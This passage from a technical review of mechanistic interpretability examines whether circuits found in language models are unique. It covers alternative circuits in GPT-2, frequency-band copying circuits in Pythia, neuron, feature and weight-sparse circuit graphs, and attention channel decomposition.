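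They also asked whether the three edges are indispensable. Removing them from the circuits found with the penalty lowered average accuracy to 52.3%. With the edges banned, the search found no circuit with over 80% accuracy. But when they split the task by the order of the names, it found sparse, working circuits for each half without any of the three edges. They conclude that no edge is essential.

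However, splitting the task makes it easier. The answer is always the first name in one half, which has prompts such as *Mary and John …, John gave …*, and always the second name in the other. A circuit could solve either half by choosing a fixed position, without detecting which name appears twice. The original task prevents this by mixing the two orders, and the search failed on it without the three edges.

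When the researchers removed any one of the three edges from the full model, accuracy stayed above 99%, but it fell to about 31% when they removed any two. This is surprising because the edges form a single chain, so removing one should already break it. The paper doesn't explain why removing a second edge lowers accuracy so much.

### Could the model contain both mechanisms?

If A and B were independent mechanisms, B should still work without A. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges and about 30,000 others, yet accuracy falls to 46%. In y = max(b, c), by contrast, c still gives the right output without b.

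One possible reason is that the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, like the factor a in y = a · max(b, c). Another is that the remaining edges interfere with B once A is missing. Removing only A's 1,062 unshared edges would help distinguish these explanations. The search also favours this kind of failure, because its third term rewards circuits whose removal makes the model fail.

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that low-overlap pairs should exist. They treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the logits, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect. For circuits of s edges from a graph of E, this requires

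C(E, s) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where C(E, s) is the number of such circuits, B is a bound on each edge's contribution, δ is the tolerance, and D is the number of prompts times the number of logits to match. Finding a pair with low overlap requires an even larger number of circuits.

The right-hand side is at least 2^D. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge per head or MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than 2^156 circuits of any given size. Matching two logits on 78 prompts makes D equal to 156, so the proof guarantees nothing for a dataset of ordinary size. It also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and assumes that they agree with the full model.

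### Compensation after ablation

Models contain some redundancy, such as the backup heads for indirect object identification. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe a more general form, which they studied in factual recall. When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token. The effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of the compensation.

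Compensation complicates any measurement that relies on ablation. Suppose a layer directly adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and a later layer adds an extra 1.5 when the first is missing. Ablating the first layer then lowers the logit by only 0.5 instead of 2. A search that ranks parts by their total effect could drop the first layer, and the resulting circuit might work only because the later layer compensates.

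Chen and colleagues say their result is not compensation because their alternative circuits are already active in the intact model. But they test each circuit with all other edges set to zero. This shows what the circuit can do in isolation, but its edges may carry quite different signals in a normal run. Measuring those signals and checking whether later components use them would test the claim better.

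### How the search creates differences

Chen and colleagues' reruns of other methods also show how much the result depends on the search. ACDC tests the heads within a layer in an arbitrary order, so they shuffled that order and kept the threshold the same.

| Replacement for removed edges | Edges per circuit, on average | Edges found in every run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from corrupted prompts | 353 | 174 | 90.75% |
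| Zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 87.50% |

About half of an average circuit appeared in every run with corrupted prompts, compared with only 14% with zeros. The model was the same throughout, so the differences between runs came from the procedure.

The overlap between circuits also depends on how success is defined. When the researchers used Edge Pruning, a method that learns a mask, to find circuits that match the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.34. When they scored only the task answer, the lowest overlap fell to 0.064. Chen and colleagues regard the greater agreement under the first criterion as only apparent stability. It could also mean that fewer circuits can reproduce all the model's predictions than can choose between two names. The circuits from the first search were larger, but chance overlap at these sizes is below 0.01, so size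 explains little of the difference.

### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same and varied how common the words were, without deliberately trying to make the circuits differ. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, based on how often they occur in Pythia's training data. A fifth condition mixes the bands in proportion to natural frequency. They ran ACDC on three sets of prompts for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

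| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. But the circuits did almost as well on other conditions as on their own, so the difference in edges may not mean that the model copies rare and common words differently. The paper calls this mismatch between edges and performance "phantom specialization".

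Most of the variation in edges was unrelated to frequency. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three extractions from the same frequency band. Yet across the five models, a circuit was 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate on another extraction's test prompts as on its own. About 1% of the edges found in only one condition appeared in all three extractions, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges common to all five conditions.

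However, requiring an edge to appear in every condition is too strict. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges shared by all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Keeping edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The necessary connections therefore recur across most conditions, but any single search may miss some of them.

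In one case, circuits transferred less well than the averages suggest. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two lower bands scored 92.1% on words from the two higher bands, but circuits from the higher bands scored only 71.7% on words from the lower bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger. That would fit a shared mechanism that needs more of its connections for rare words, but the circuits still aren't fully interchangeable.

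Another of their tests is weaker than it appears. They report that adding the edges specific to one band to the common core produced a gain, 81% to 97% of which carried over to other conditions. But the gains equal the gap between the core and the full circuit, and elsewhere they report that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The researchers therefore probably added all the edges outside the core. Many of those edges also belong to other conditions' circuits, so they should help there.

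### Swapping internal states

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the model represents the bands in the same way. They took the residual stream at the final position from a prompt with words from one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt with words from another. If the representations are interchangeable, the model should produce the first prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and their success rates for swaps between bands were within 0.4 percentage points of those for swaps within a band.

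This is good evidence that the model encodes the answer in the same format for every band. It is weaker evidence about how the model reaches the answer, because the swaps worked best late in the network. In Pythia-160m, for example, the best layer was the last of twelve. By then the final position may already hold the target, so two different mechanisms could pass the test if they produced the answer in the same format. Swaps in the first three layers never transferred the target.

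The researchers did find one difference between rare and common words. Using the logit lens to read predictions from each layer, they saw the model reach its final prediction 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61% to 72% for common ones. They couldn't identify the cause, but a single mechanism can apparently need more layers for some inputs.

### A task with two different rules

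These tests are useful only if they can detect different mechanisms. To check whether they can, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could therefore have different answers.

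Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised rule, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the opposite. The researchers then ran their usual pipeline on those six.

| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 0.79 | 0.21 (0.14 by chance) |
| Accuracy of a circuit on new prompts | about 1.00 | 0.58 |

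The pipeline can therefore detect different mechanisms when one depends on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. This separation is unusually clean, and the researchers acknowledge that the result doesn't show the pipeline would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a pretrained model.

The main comparison was also repeated on subject–verb agreement, with prompts that put a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. The main analysis used three frequency bands matched for word length. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as repeated extractions from the same band, and their edges again transferred well. The edges found in most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Only Pythia-410m showed a statistically significant advantage (1.9 percentage points) for a circuit's own band. Circuits for rare words were not consistently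 larger this time, and transfer from common to rare words worked better than the reverse in four of the five models. The asymmetry in the copying task therefore doesn't seem to be a general effect of word frequency.

The agreement experiment didn't include swaps of internal states. Both experiments used only Pythia models and applied one decision per edge to all token positions, so the circuits wouldn't show if two bands used the same edge at different positions. They also wouldn't show differences between features inside a component. On the copying task, the transfer test could reliably detect an own-band advantage only if it was at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

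### Redundancy, artefact or too much detail

There is good evidence that individual steps are redundant, since backup heads can take over from name movers and one layer can compensate for another. The evidence for whole redundant circuits is much weaker. GPT-2 fell to chance after losing either of Chen and colleagues' circuits, and the Pythia models lost nearly all their copying accuracy after losing any one of the 75 copying circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe their results as consistent with several independent pathways, but not as direct evidence for them.

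The search and the ablation method cause some of the differences between circuits. Reordering the heads changes the circuits ACDC finds, and ablating with zeros instead of corrupted activations makes them less stable. These effects are a more plausible explanation for Chen and colleagues' pair of circuits than two complete mechanisms, especially since the three-edge circuit seems to depend on an attention pattern that zero ablation creates.

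For the copying task, the edges also seem to give more detail than is needed to describe the mechanism. Transformers commonly copy in two steps, with previous token heads feeding induction heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that previous token heads were overrepresented in the common core of every model. In Pythia-1.4b, that core included all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head. Two circuits can therefore include different edges between these heads and still carry out the same two steps.

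Chen and colleagues found that their two circuits distribute edges differently across layers, but they didn't compare the roles of the heads. The difference in wiring is a reason to look for different mechanisms, but it doesn't show whether the circuits follow different algorithms. Testing the name and position signals in each circuit, as earlier work did for the hand-made circuit, would be more informative than comparing edges.

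### Do neuron circuits avoid the problem?

Two lists of neurons can't differ in wiring, because they don't include connections, but they can differ in which neurons they include. For example, b and c in y = max(b, c) could be MLP neurons, and either would be enough. A privileged basis makes individual neurons natural units of computation, but two of them can still have the same function.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested circuits made of individual neurons and their connections in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own, without the network's other neurons and connections, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

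Knowing both the neurons and the wiring of a circuit didn't settle its algorithm in experiments by Méloux and colleagues. They tried to describe each neuron as a logic gate by dividing its activity into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. The same neuron could count as a different gate depending on where they divided its activity. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent descriptions each.

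The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, although the researchers left out the densest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This suggests that having to perform more tasks limits the alternatives. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

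These counts overstate the number of different mechanisms. If a working circuit leaves out ten connections that make no difference, adding them back in every combination gives 1,024 working circuits with the same mechanism. Méloux and colleagues report that more than one explanation remained even when they chose the sparsest circuit, so unnecessary connections can't account for all the ambiguity. They caution that their networks differ greatly from language models.

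The evidence on neurons in language models is less direct. Li and Subramani's results show that two largely different sets of neurons can both be specific to a task. They don't show that each set is enough to perform it. Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, but Chen and colleagues' edge circuits passed similar tests even though alternative circuits existed.

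The overlap penalty would work just as well on a mask over MLP neurons. Using it to search for agreement neurons, with ablated activations replaced by averages or by activations from corrupted prompts instead of zeros, would show whether a second set of 200 neurons can do the same job.

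## Can neurons and connections be put into one graph?

A graph of individual neurons with measured edges would show both which neurons matter and how they connect, but even GPT-2 small has too many pairs of neurons to test them all. Some researchers therefore choose a small set of neurons first and measure only the edges between them. Others replace the neurons with learned features, or train models that have few connections.

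### How few neurons are enough?

Choosing the neurons first only helps if a small number of them can account for the task. Earlier results suggested that they couldn't, but the "neurons" in those results were output coordinates. Hanna and colleagues (2025) needed about as large a share of these as of the model's components, and Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features also used the outputs of MLP blocks. On subject–verb agreement, circuits made of MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates, in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

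The size of a circuit depends heavily on whether its units are neurons or output coordinates. An active neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds a direction, a list of 4,096 numbers, to the residual stream. Suppose a later component reads along the same direction, and all 4,096 entries have the same size. Then one neuron is enough to pass on the whole signal, but passing on 85% of it takes about 3,480 output coordinates. The measured gap is smaller, presumably because some entries are larger than others and the neurons in a block share the same coordinates.

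The attribution scores fit this explanation. They vary more between MLP neurons than between output coordinates, so the few highest-scoring neurons account for more of the total effect than the few highest-scoring coordinates do. The top neurons are also spread fairly evenly through the model, whereas the top output coordinates of MLP blocks are concentrated in the last two layers. A graph of those coordinates would therefore show little of what happens in earlier layers.

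MLP neurons also did about as well as features from sparse autoencoders. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than feature circuits, but relevance patching removed this difference, and about 200 neurons were then enough. The comparison used only four kinds of short agreement sentence, so it may not hold for more complicated tasks.

The positions of the high-scoring neurons suggest a route for information about the subject's number. In prompts such as *The secretaries near the cars*, the high-scoring neurons at *secretaries* and *near* are mostly in middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. Those at *cars* are mostly in very late layers and concern the form of the verb. Something has to carry the subject's number to *cars*, but the list of neurons doesn't show what does.

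### Measuring edges between neurons

To add edges, Arora and colleagues take the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and use relevance patching to estimate how much of each neuron's activity comes from each earlier neuron. They then convert this into an effect on the output, which they call the attribution flow from sender s to receiver t:

flow(s → t) = (part of t's activity that comes from s / t's activity) × score of t

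If t has an activity of 4 and a score of 2, and s supplies 1 of the 4, the flow is ¼ × 2 = 0.5. The flow is the same if t's activity is −4 and s supplies −1, so edges into neurons with negative activity are easy to compare with other edges.

The part that comes from s can be a total or a direct effect. In the chain network, where a = x, b = a and y = b, the total effect of a on y includes the path through b, so a graph of total effects has an edge from a to y even though a is not a direct input to y. To get direct effects, Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at every MLP block between the two neurons, which removes the edge from a to y. The remaining influence travels through the residual stream and attention heads, whose attention weights the method holds fixed. An edge between neurons at different positions therefore combines the contributions of all the heads that connect them.

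The choice between direct and total effects also arises when ranking neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* used direct effects and then checked the result against total effects. Ranking by direct effects underrates neurons that act through later MLP blocks, while ranking by total effects can count the same effect twice, once for each of two successive neurons. In Pythia-1b, the two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. All 18 neurons in the final agreement circuit were among the top 35 in both. The choice therefore hardly matters for a very small circuit, but it could change most of the nodes in a graph that starts from a thousand neurons.

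In the edge test by Arora and colleagues, ranking edges by direct effect worked better than ranking them by total effect or by integrated gradients. With about 10⁵ edges, the circuit reached a faithfulness of over 80%. The paper describes these edges as 10% of the candidates, but it also gives the number of candidates as up to 5 × 10⁵, which would make them 20%. A thousand neurons form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so 5 × 10⁵ is right as an upper limit. The 10% would be correct if the candidates included every pair in both directions, or if the circuit had closer to 50,000 edges.

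Either way, the graph is not very sparse. A circuit of 200 neurons can have at most 19,900 edges. Since about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, keeping all the edges between them gives a smaller graph with a better score. The comparison isn't exact, because the score for 200 neurons comes from a search that used corrupted prompts, while the edge scores don't use any.

It is also unclear how much the 80% depends on the edges. Arora and colleagues say they evaluate edge circuits in the same way as neuron circuits, using a formula that replaces the activity of neurons with averages. They remove a neuron when it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. If they ablate nothing else, deleting an edge has no effect until it disconnects a neuron, so the result depends only on which neurons remain. Ablating individual edges would test the connections.

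For edges between whole components, relevance patching has no clear advantage over edge attribution patching, a simpler method. On the MIB benchmark in Llama 3.1 8B, both have an average circuit-model distance of 0.08.

### From Dallas to Austin

The question *What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?* requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is tuned to follow instructions, answers this and 49 similar questions. They started from the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum. They excluded 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions.

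This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| State | 6 | The idea of a state, in English or in several languages; statehood |
| Capital | 6 | The idea of a capital, in English or in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
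| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts that involve capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | For one neuron, words ending in *un* |

The researchers tested each group by steering it, which means multiplying the activity of its neurons by a number between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and they report that the changes fit the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

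The researchers could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state (from *Austin* to *Texas*, for instance) on most of the dataset's 50 questions by varying the activity of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group between zero and twice its normal value. Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring the insides of language models, shows a similar result for a graph of learned features, where suppressing the features for "capital" makes the model answer *Texas*.

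The six groups match those that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found for the same question in 2025, using learned features in a different model. This is good evidence that the two-step route isn't an artefact of one choice of unit. Arora and colleagues consider the match striking, but it is less so because they picked the 23 neurons by hand and already knew which groups to expect. Some labels are also imprecise. According to the descriptions, neither "Dallas" neuron is specific to Dallas.

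The steering experiments show that most of the groups influence the answer, but they don't show that the 23 neurons could produce it without the other 234. They also test the nodes more than the edges. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons would have the same effect on the answer whether or not those neurons got their information from the "Dallas" neurons. Suppressing the "Dallas" neurons and measuring the activity of the "Texas" neurons would test that edge more directly.

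### Graphs of learned features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. Learned features are supposed to have clearer meanings. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as

x = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + ε

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its activity, and ε is the error, or whatever the features fail to reproduce. A constant term is left out here for simplicity.

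In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues built circuits from such features. Arora and colleagues followed their set-up for the comparison with neurons. In this set-up, the error term is included in the circuit as a separate node if its attribution score is high enough. Including every feature and every error reproduces the model's activations exactly. But an error node has no interpretation, so a circuit can score well partly because it includes unexplained parts.

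Features of this kind describe what the stream contains before and after an MLP block, but not how the block turns one feature into another. An experimenter can use gradients to estimate the connection between two features on one prompt, but it might be different on another prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Even if it activates a certain feature after the MLP block on one input, there may be other inputs where the surname feature is active and the later one isn't.

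The paper therefore uses transcoders, which replace the MLP block instead of describing its inputs or outputs. A transcoder is a much wider MLP block, trained to reproduce the original's output with few of its units, called features, active. Like an MLP neuron, each feature reads from one direction and writes to another. The dot product of one feature's writing direction and a later feature's reading direction is the strength of their connection, which is the same for every prompt (normalisation aside). Whether the connection is in use still depends on which features are active.

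Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this idea in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which introduced attribution graphs. Their method uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Building a graph for one prompt takes four main steps.

1. Replace all the model's MLP blocks with the trained transcoder. The result is the replacement model.
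2. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values it produces.
3. At every layer and position, add the difference between the original MLP output and the transcoder's output. With these error terms, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Draw a graph whose nodes are the input tokens, active features, error terms and likely output tokens. Then remove the nodes and edges that contribute little.

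After the second step, the only nonlinear operation left is the one inside each feature. An edge's weight is the source node's activity multiplied by a number that stays fixed for the prompt, and the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input, apart from constant terms. Gradient-based estimates add no error of their own in such a graph, unlike attribution patching in the original model.

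The drawback is that the graph describes the replacement model, which often disagrees with the original model when the error terms are left out. The interpretability company Goodfire trained its own transcoders for *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, and the best cross-layer version had a token accuracy of 59%, presumably the share of tokens for which both models make the same top prediction. Goodfire says this is consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues. In a graph for a single prompt, the error terms make up for these differences, but they have no incoming edges, so a route can't be traced back past an error term.

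A graph of MLP neurons avoids this problem because its nodes are the model's own units. It still relies on simplified gradients, but Arora and colleagues test the chosen neurons in the original model. They therefore argue that new kinds of learned feature should have to outperform MLP neurons, a comparison that recent work on circuits has often omitted.

Connections can also help distinguish units that look alike. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two features related to the colour green. One connects to later features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, such as continuing *#6dbe5b*. The other connects to features for naming colours in different languages and in code, including one that promotes the word *green*. The connections show this difference clearly, but a label based on the tokens each feature seems to promote could miss it.

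### Models trained to have few connections

The methods so far look for a small graph in a model whose parts are almost all connected. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead train models in which most connections don't exist. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

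Neurons and connections can be put into one graph by treating each nonzero weight as an edge. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a single coordinate of the residual stream that a component reads from or writes to. The smallest possible MLP circuit has three nodes (a read, a neuron and a write) and two edges.

Weight sparsity can also make a single output coordinate a natural unit. An ordinary transformer works equally well with a rotated residual stream, but in a weight-sparse model a rotation would generally fill the matrices with non-zero weights, so training favours particular axes.

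Weight sparsity also makes a list of nodes more informative, because most of the possible connections between those nodes are absent. Gao and colleagues can therefore use a learned mask to search for nodes alone, then keep the remaining weights between them to get a small graph.

They trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen level of performance with everything outside it set to its average value. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code.

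This ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the sparse circuits have 16 times fewer nodes. Suppose a circuit has ten coordinates that feed into ten neurons. In an ordinary model, every coordinate connects to every neuron, which gives 100 edges, including any that the task doesn't need. If each neuron in a sparse model connects to only two of the coordinates, the same number of nodes has 20 edges. Part of the reduction may therefore come from the absence of unused connections, although having fewer connections makes a circuit easier to understand.

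The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues hope that, because there are so few connections, researchers could find such circuits by following the weights, without choosing a task first.

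Another circuit determines whether a list is flat and needs one closing bracket, or nested and needs two. Its simplified form has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and writes the average to the stream as a measure of nesting depth. A second head turns this measure into a yes-or-no signal for whether the list is nested.

This description predicts that a longer list will make the model miss a nested list, because the first head takes an average and extra items would dilute the signal. Gao and colleagues found that this happened in the complete model as well as in the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way, so the mechanism may not be limited to sparse models. The prediction is better evidence for the circuit than the circuit's size or faithfulness, because it concerns inputs that the researchers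 didn't use to find the circuit.

They examined only three circuits in this much detail and chose tasks that looked simple. Each took about a day of work, including removing unnecessary nodes by hand. In a few cases they also removed nodes that seemed redundant and rescaled the others to compensate, which they warn can hide more complicated behaviour.

The main drawback is reduced capability. With the total number of parameters fixed, removing more weights makes a model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Increasing the total improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In a post about the work, *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*,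 they say their main aim is to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

To study existing models, they also train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that convert the activations of each into those of the other before every attention and MLP layer. They train the sparse model so that parts of the two can be combined without changing the ordinary model's predictions. The results are preliminary. Each bridge works much like a sparse autoencoder, so this approach again relies on a replacement that may not match the original exactly.

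### Pruning blocks, heads and neurons together

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* for leaving edges out of the search. They say that searching for edges takes so much memory and computation that existing methods treat heads and MLP blocks as indivisible.

Like Edge Pruning, this method learns masks, but for units of several sizes at once: attention and MLP blocks, heads, and single units inside them. Removing a whole block also removes everything inside it.

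They compared the two methods, among others, on GPT-2 small.

| Task | Method | MLP blocks removed | MLP neurons removed | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Edge Pruning | 0% | 0% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| | Multi-granular | 50% | 73.6% | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| Gendered pronouns | Edge Pruning | 0% | 0% | 0.070 | 98.8% |
| | Multi-granular | 75% | 91.1% | 0.337 | 98.4% |
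| Greater-Than | Edge Pruning | 0% | 0% | 0.044 | 97.0% |
| | Multi-granular | 50% | 90.9% | 0.048 | 99.2% |

Haider and colleagues conclude that their circuits are much more compact than Edge Pruning's. This is true in terms of nodes, but the comparison doesn't count edges. It counts a block as kept if even one of its connections remains, so Edge Pruning can remove most of a block's connections without its circuit counting as any smaller. Edge Pruning can't remove single neurons, while the new method keeps every connection between the units it selects. Edge Pruning's circuits also match the full model's predictions more closely on all three tasks, as measured by KL divergence.

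The results show that many neurons inside the blocks of an edge circuit are unnecessary for the task. The method also needs only between a third and an eleventh as much memory as earlier methods, and it can run on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40-gigabyte GPU. These are good reasons to begin a search with nodes, but they don't show that the edges between those nodes are uninformative.

The same experiment gives some further evidence about the choice of "neuron", because it has separate masks for MLP neurons and for the output coordinates of MLP blocks. On indirect object identification it kept 26.4% of the neurons and 40.1% of the coordinates, or about 9,700 and 3,700 units. On all three tasks, a larger share of the neurons than of the coordinates could be removed, but the difference was far smaller than the hundredfold one Arora and colleagues found on subject–verb agreement. The two results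 aren't directly comparable, because Haider and colleagues pruned both kinds of unit in a single circuit, whereas Arora and colleagues looked for the best circuit of each kind separately.

### Describing hundreds of nodes automatically

Even a few hundred neurons are hard for a person to interpret, and general descriptions of them can be misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds two numbers below 100, one neuron contributes almost only when the sum ends in 1, but its automatically generated description is about the word *and* before lists. Arora and colleagues found such neurons for all ten final digits, and most of the neurons' descriptions mention numbers or dates but not the digit.

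*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes neurons by their role in a particular circuit. It calculates an attribution profile for each neuron on each prompt. The input part of the profile is how much each prompt token contributes to the neuron's activity, and the output part is how much the neuron contributes to each of the most likely next tokens. A neuron for Texas should get most of its activity from *Dallas* and contribute to *Austin*.

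Looking only at the words near where a neuron is active can miss these relationships. In a sample of 128 neurons from each layer, the preceding eight tokens explained the neurons' activity well only in the first three layers. A neuron's effect can also appear much later in the text. More than half the time, the first-MLP-block neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position than the prediction.

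ADAG groups neurons with similar profiles. If A is the similarity of two neurons' input parts and B the similarity of their output parts, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity on a prompt is

2AB / (A + B)

Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions get a similarity of zero. This keeps them apart, so that the effects of steering a group don't cancel out. On the state capitals questions, with 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. However, the groups were not very distinct. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are well separated, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

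Language models then write a description of each group, and another model tries to predict the group's profile from the description. For eight groups from the state capitals task, automatic descriptions predicted the input part about as well as human labels did, with an average correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.78 for the human labels. The automatic descriptions predicted the output part better, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. Arora and colleagues also report that ADAG found groups of neurons responsible for the effect of a prompt that gets the model to give harmful medical advice, and that steering these groups affects the behaviour.

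The profiles describe each neuron only by its connections to the circuit's inputs and outputs. In the chain network, a and b both get all their activity from x and both contribute fully to y. Their profiles are identical, so ADAG would put them in one group, hiding the edge from a to b. It would also group a and b in the conjunction, where they work in parallel. After grouping, two successive steps of a calculation can therefore look the same as two parallel ones, unless the analyst goes back to the edges between the individual neurons.

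## What travels along a connection, and what decides where it goes?

We have some idea of what an edge from an MLP neuron carries, because the neuron adds only one direction to the residual stream. An attention head in GPT-2 small can add any combination of 64 directions, so an edge between two heads shows that something useful passed between them, but not what it was. The edge also doesn't explain why the receiving head attended to one word rather than another.

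### Dividing a connection into channels

A head chooses where to attend by comparing queries with keys. Leaving out biases, position encodings and scaling, the score that links a destination position d to a source position s is

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the states of the stream at the two positions, and Ω is the product of the head's query and key matrices. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

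Ω = Σ σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

score(d, s) = Σ σ_k (x_d · u_k)(x_s · v_k)

Each part pairs one direction at the destination, u_k, with one direction at the source, v_k, and σ_k is the strength of the pairing. The parts act as separate channels. An earlier component can change the score through channel k by writing along u_k at the destination or along v_k at the source.

Suppose the stream has only two coordinates and

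```
Ω = | 3   3 |
    | 1  −1 |
```

The first channel pairs (1, 0) with (1, 1)/√2 at strength 3√2. The second pairs (0, 1) with (1, −1)/√2 at strength √2. The score for a destination (p, q) and a source (a, b) is therefore 3p(a + b) + q(a − b).

Let the stream be (1, 0) at *Mary*, (0, 1) at *John* and (0, 0) at *store*. At the final *to*, head P has written (1, 0) and head R has written (0, 1).

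| | *Mary* | *John* | *store* |
|---|---|---|---|
| From P, through the first channel | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| From R, through the second channel | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Score** | **4** | **2** | **0** |
| Attention | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Attention without P | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Attention without R | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

The first channel separates names from other words, and the second separates the two names. P supplies three of the four points in *Mary*'s score, but removing R lowers the attention to *Mary* more, because P raises *John*'s score by the same amount. If R had written (0, −1), the head would have attended mostly to *John*, through the same edge and channel. What an edge contributes therefore depends on the sign of the signal and the scores of the competing words, as well as on the channel.

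### A channel for position

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for channels like these in the weights of GPT-2 small. They started from an existing score for how strongly the output of one matrix feeds into another:

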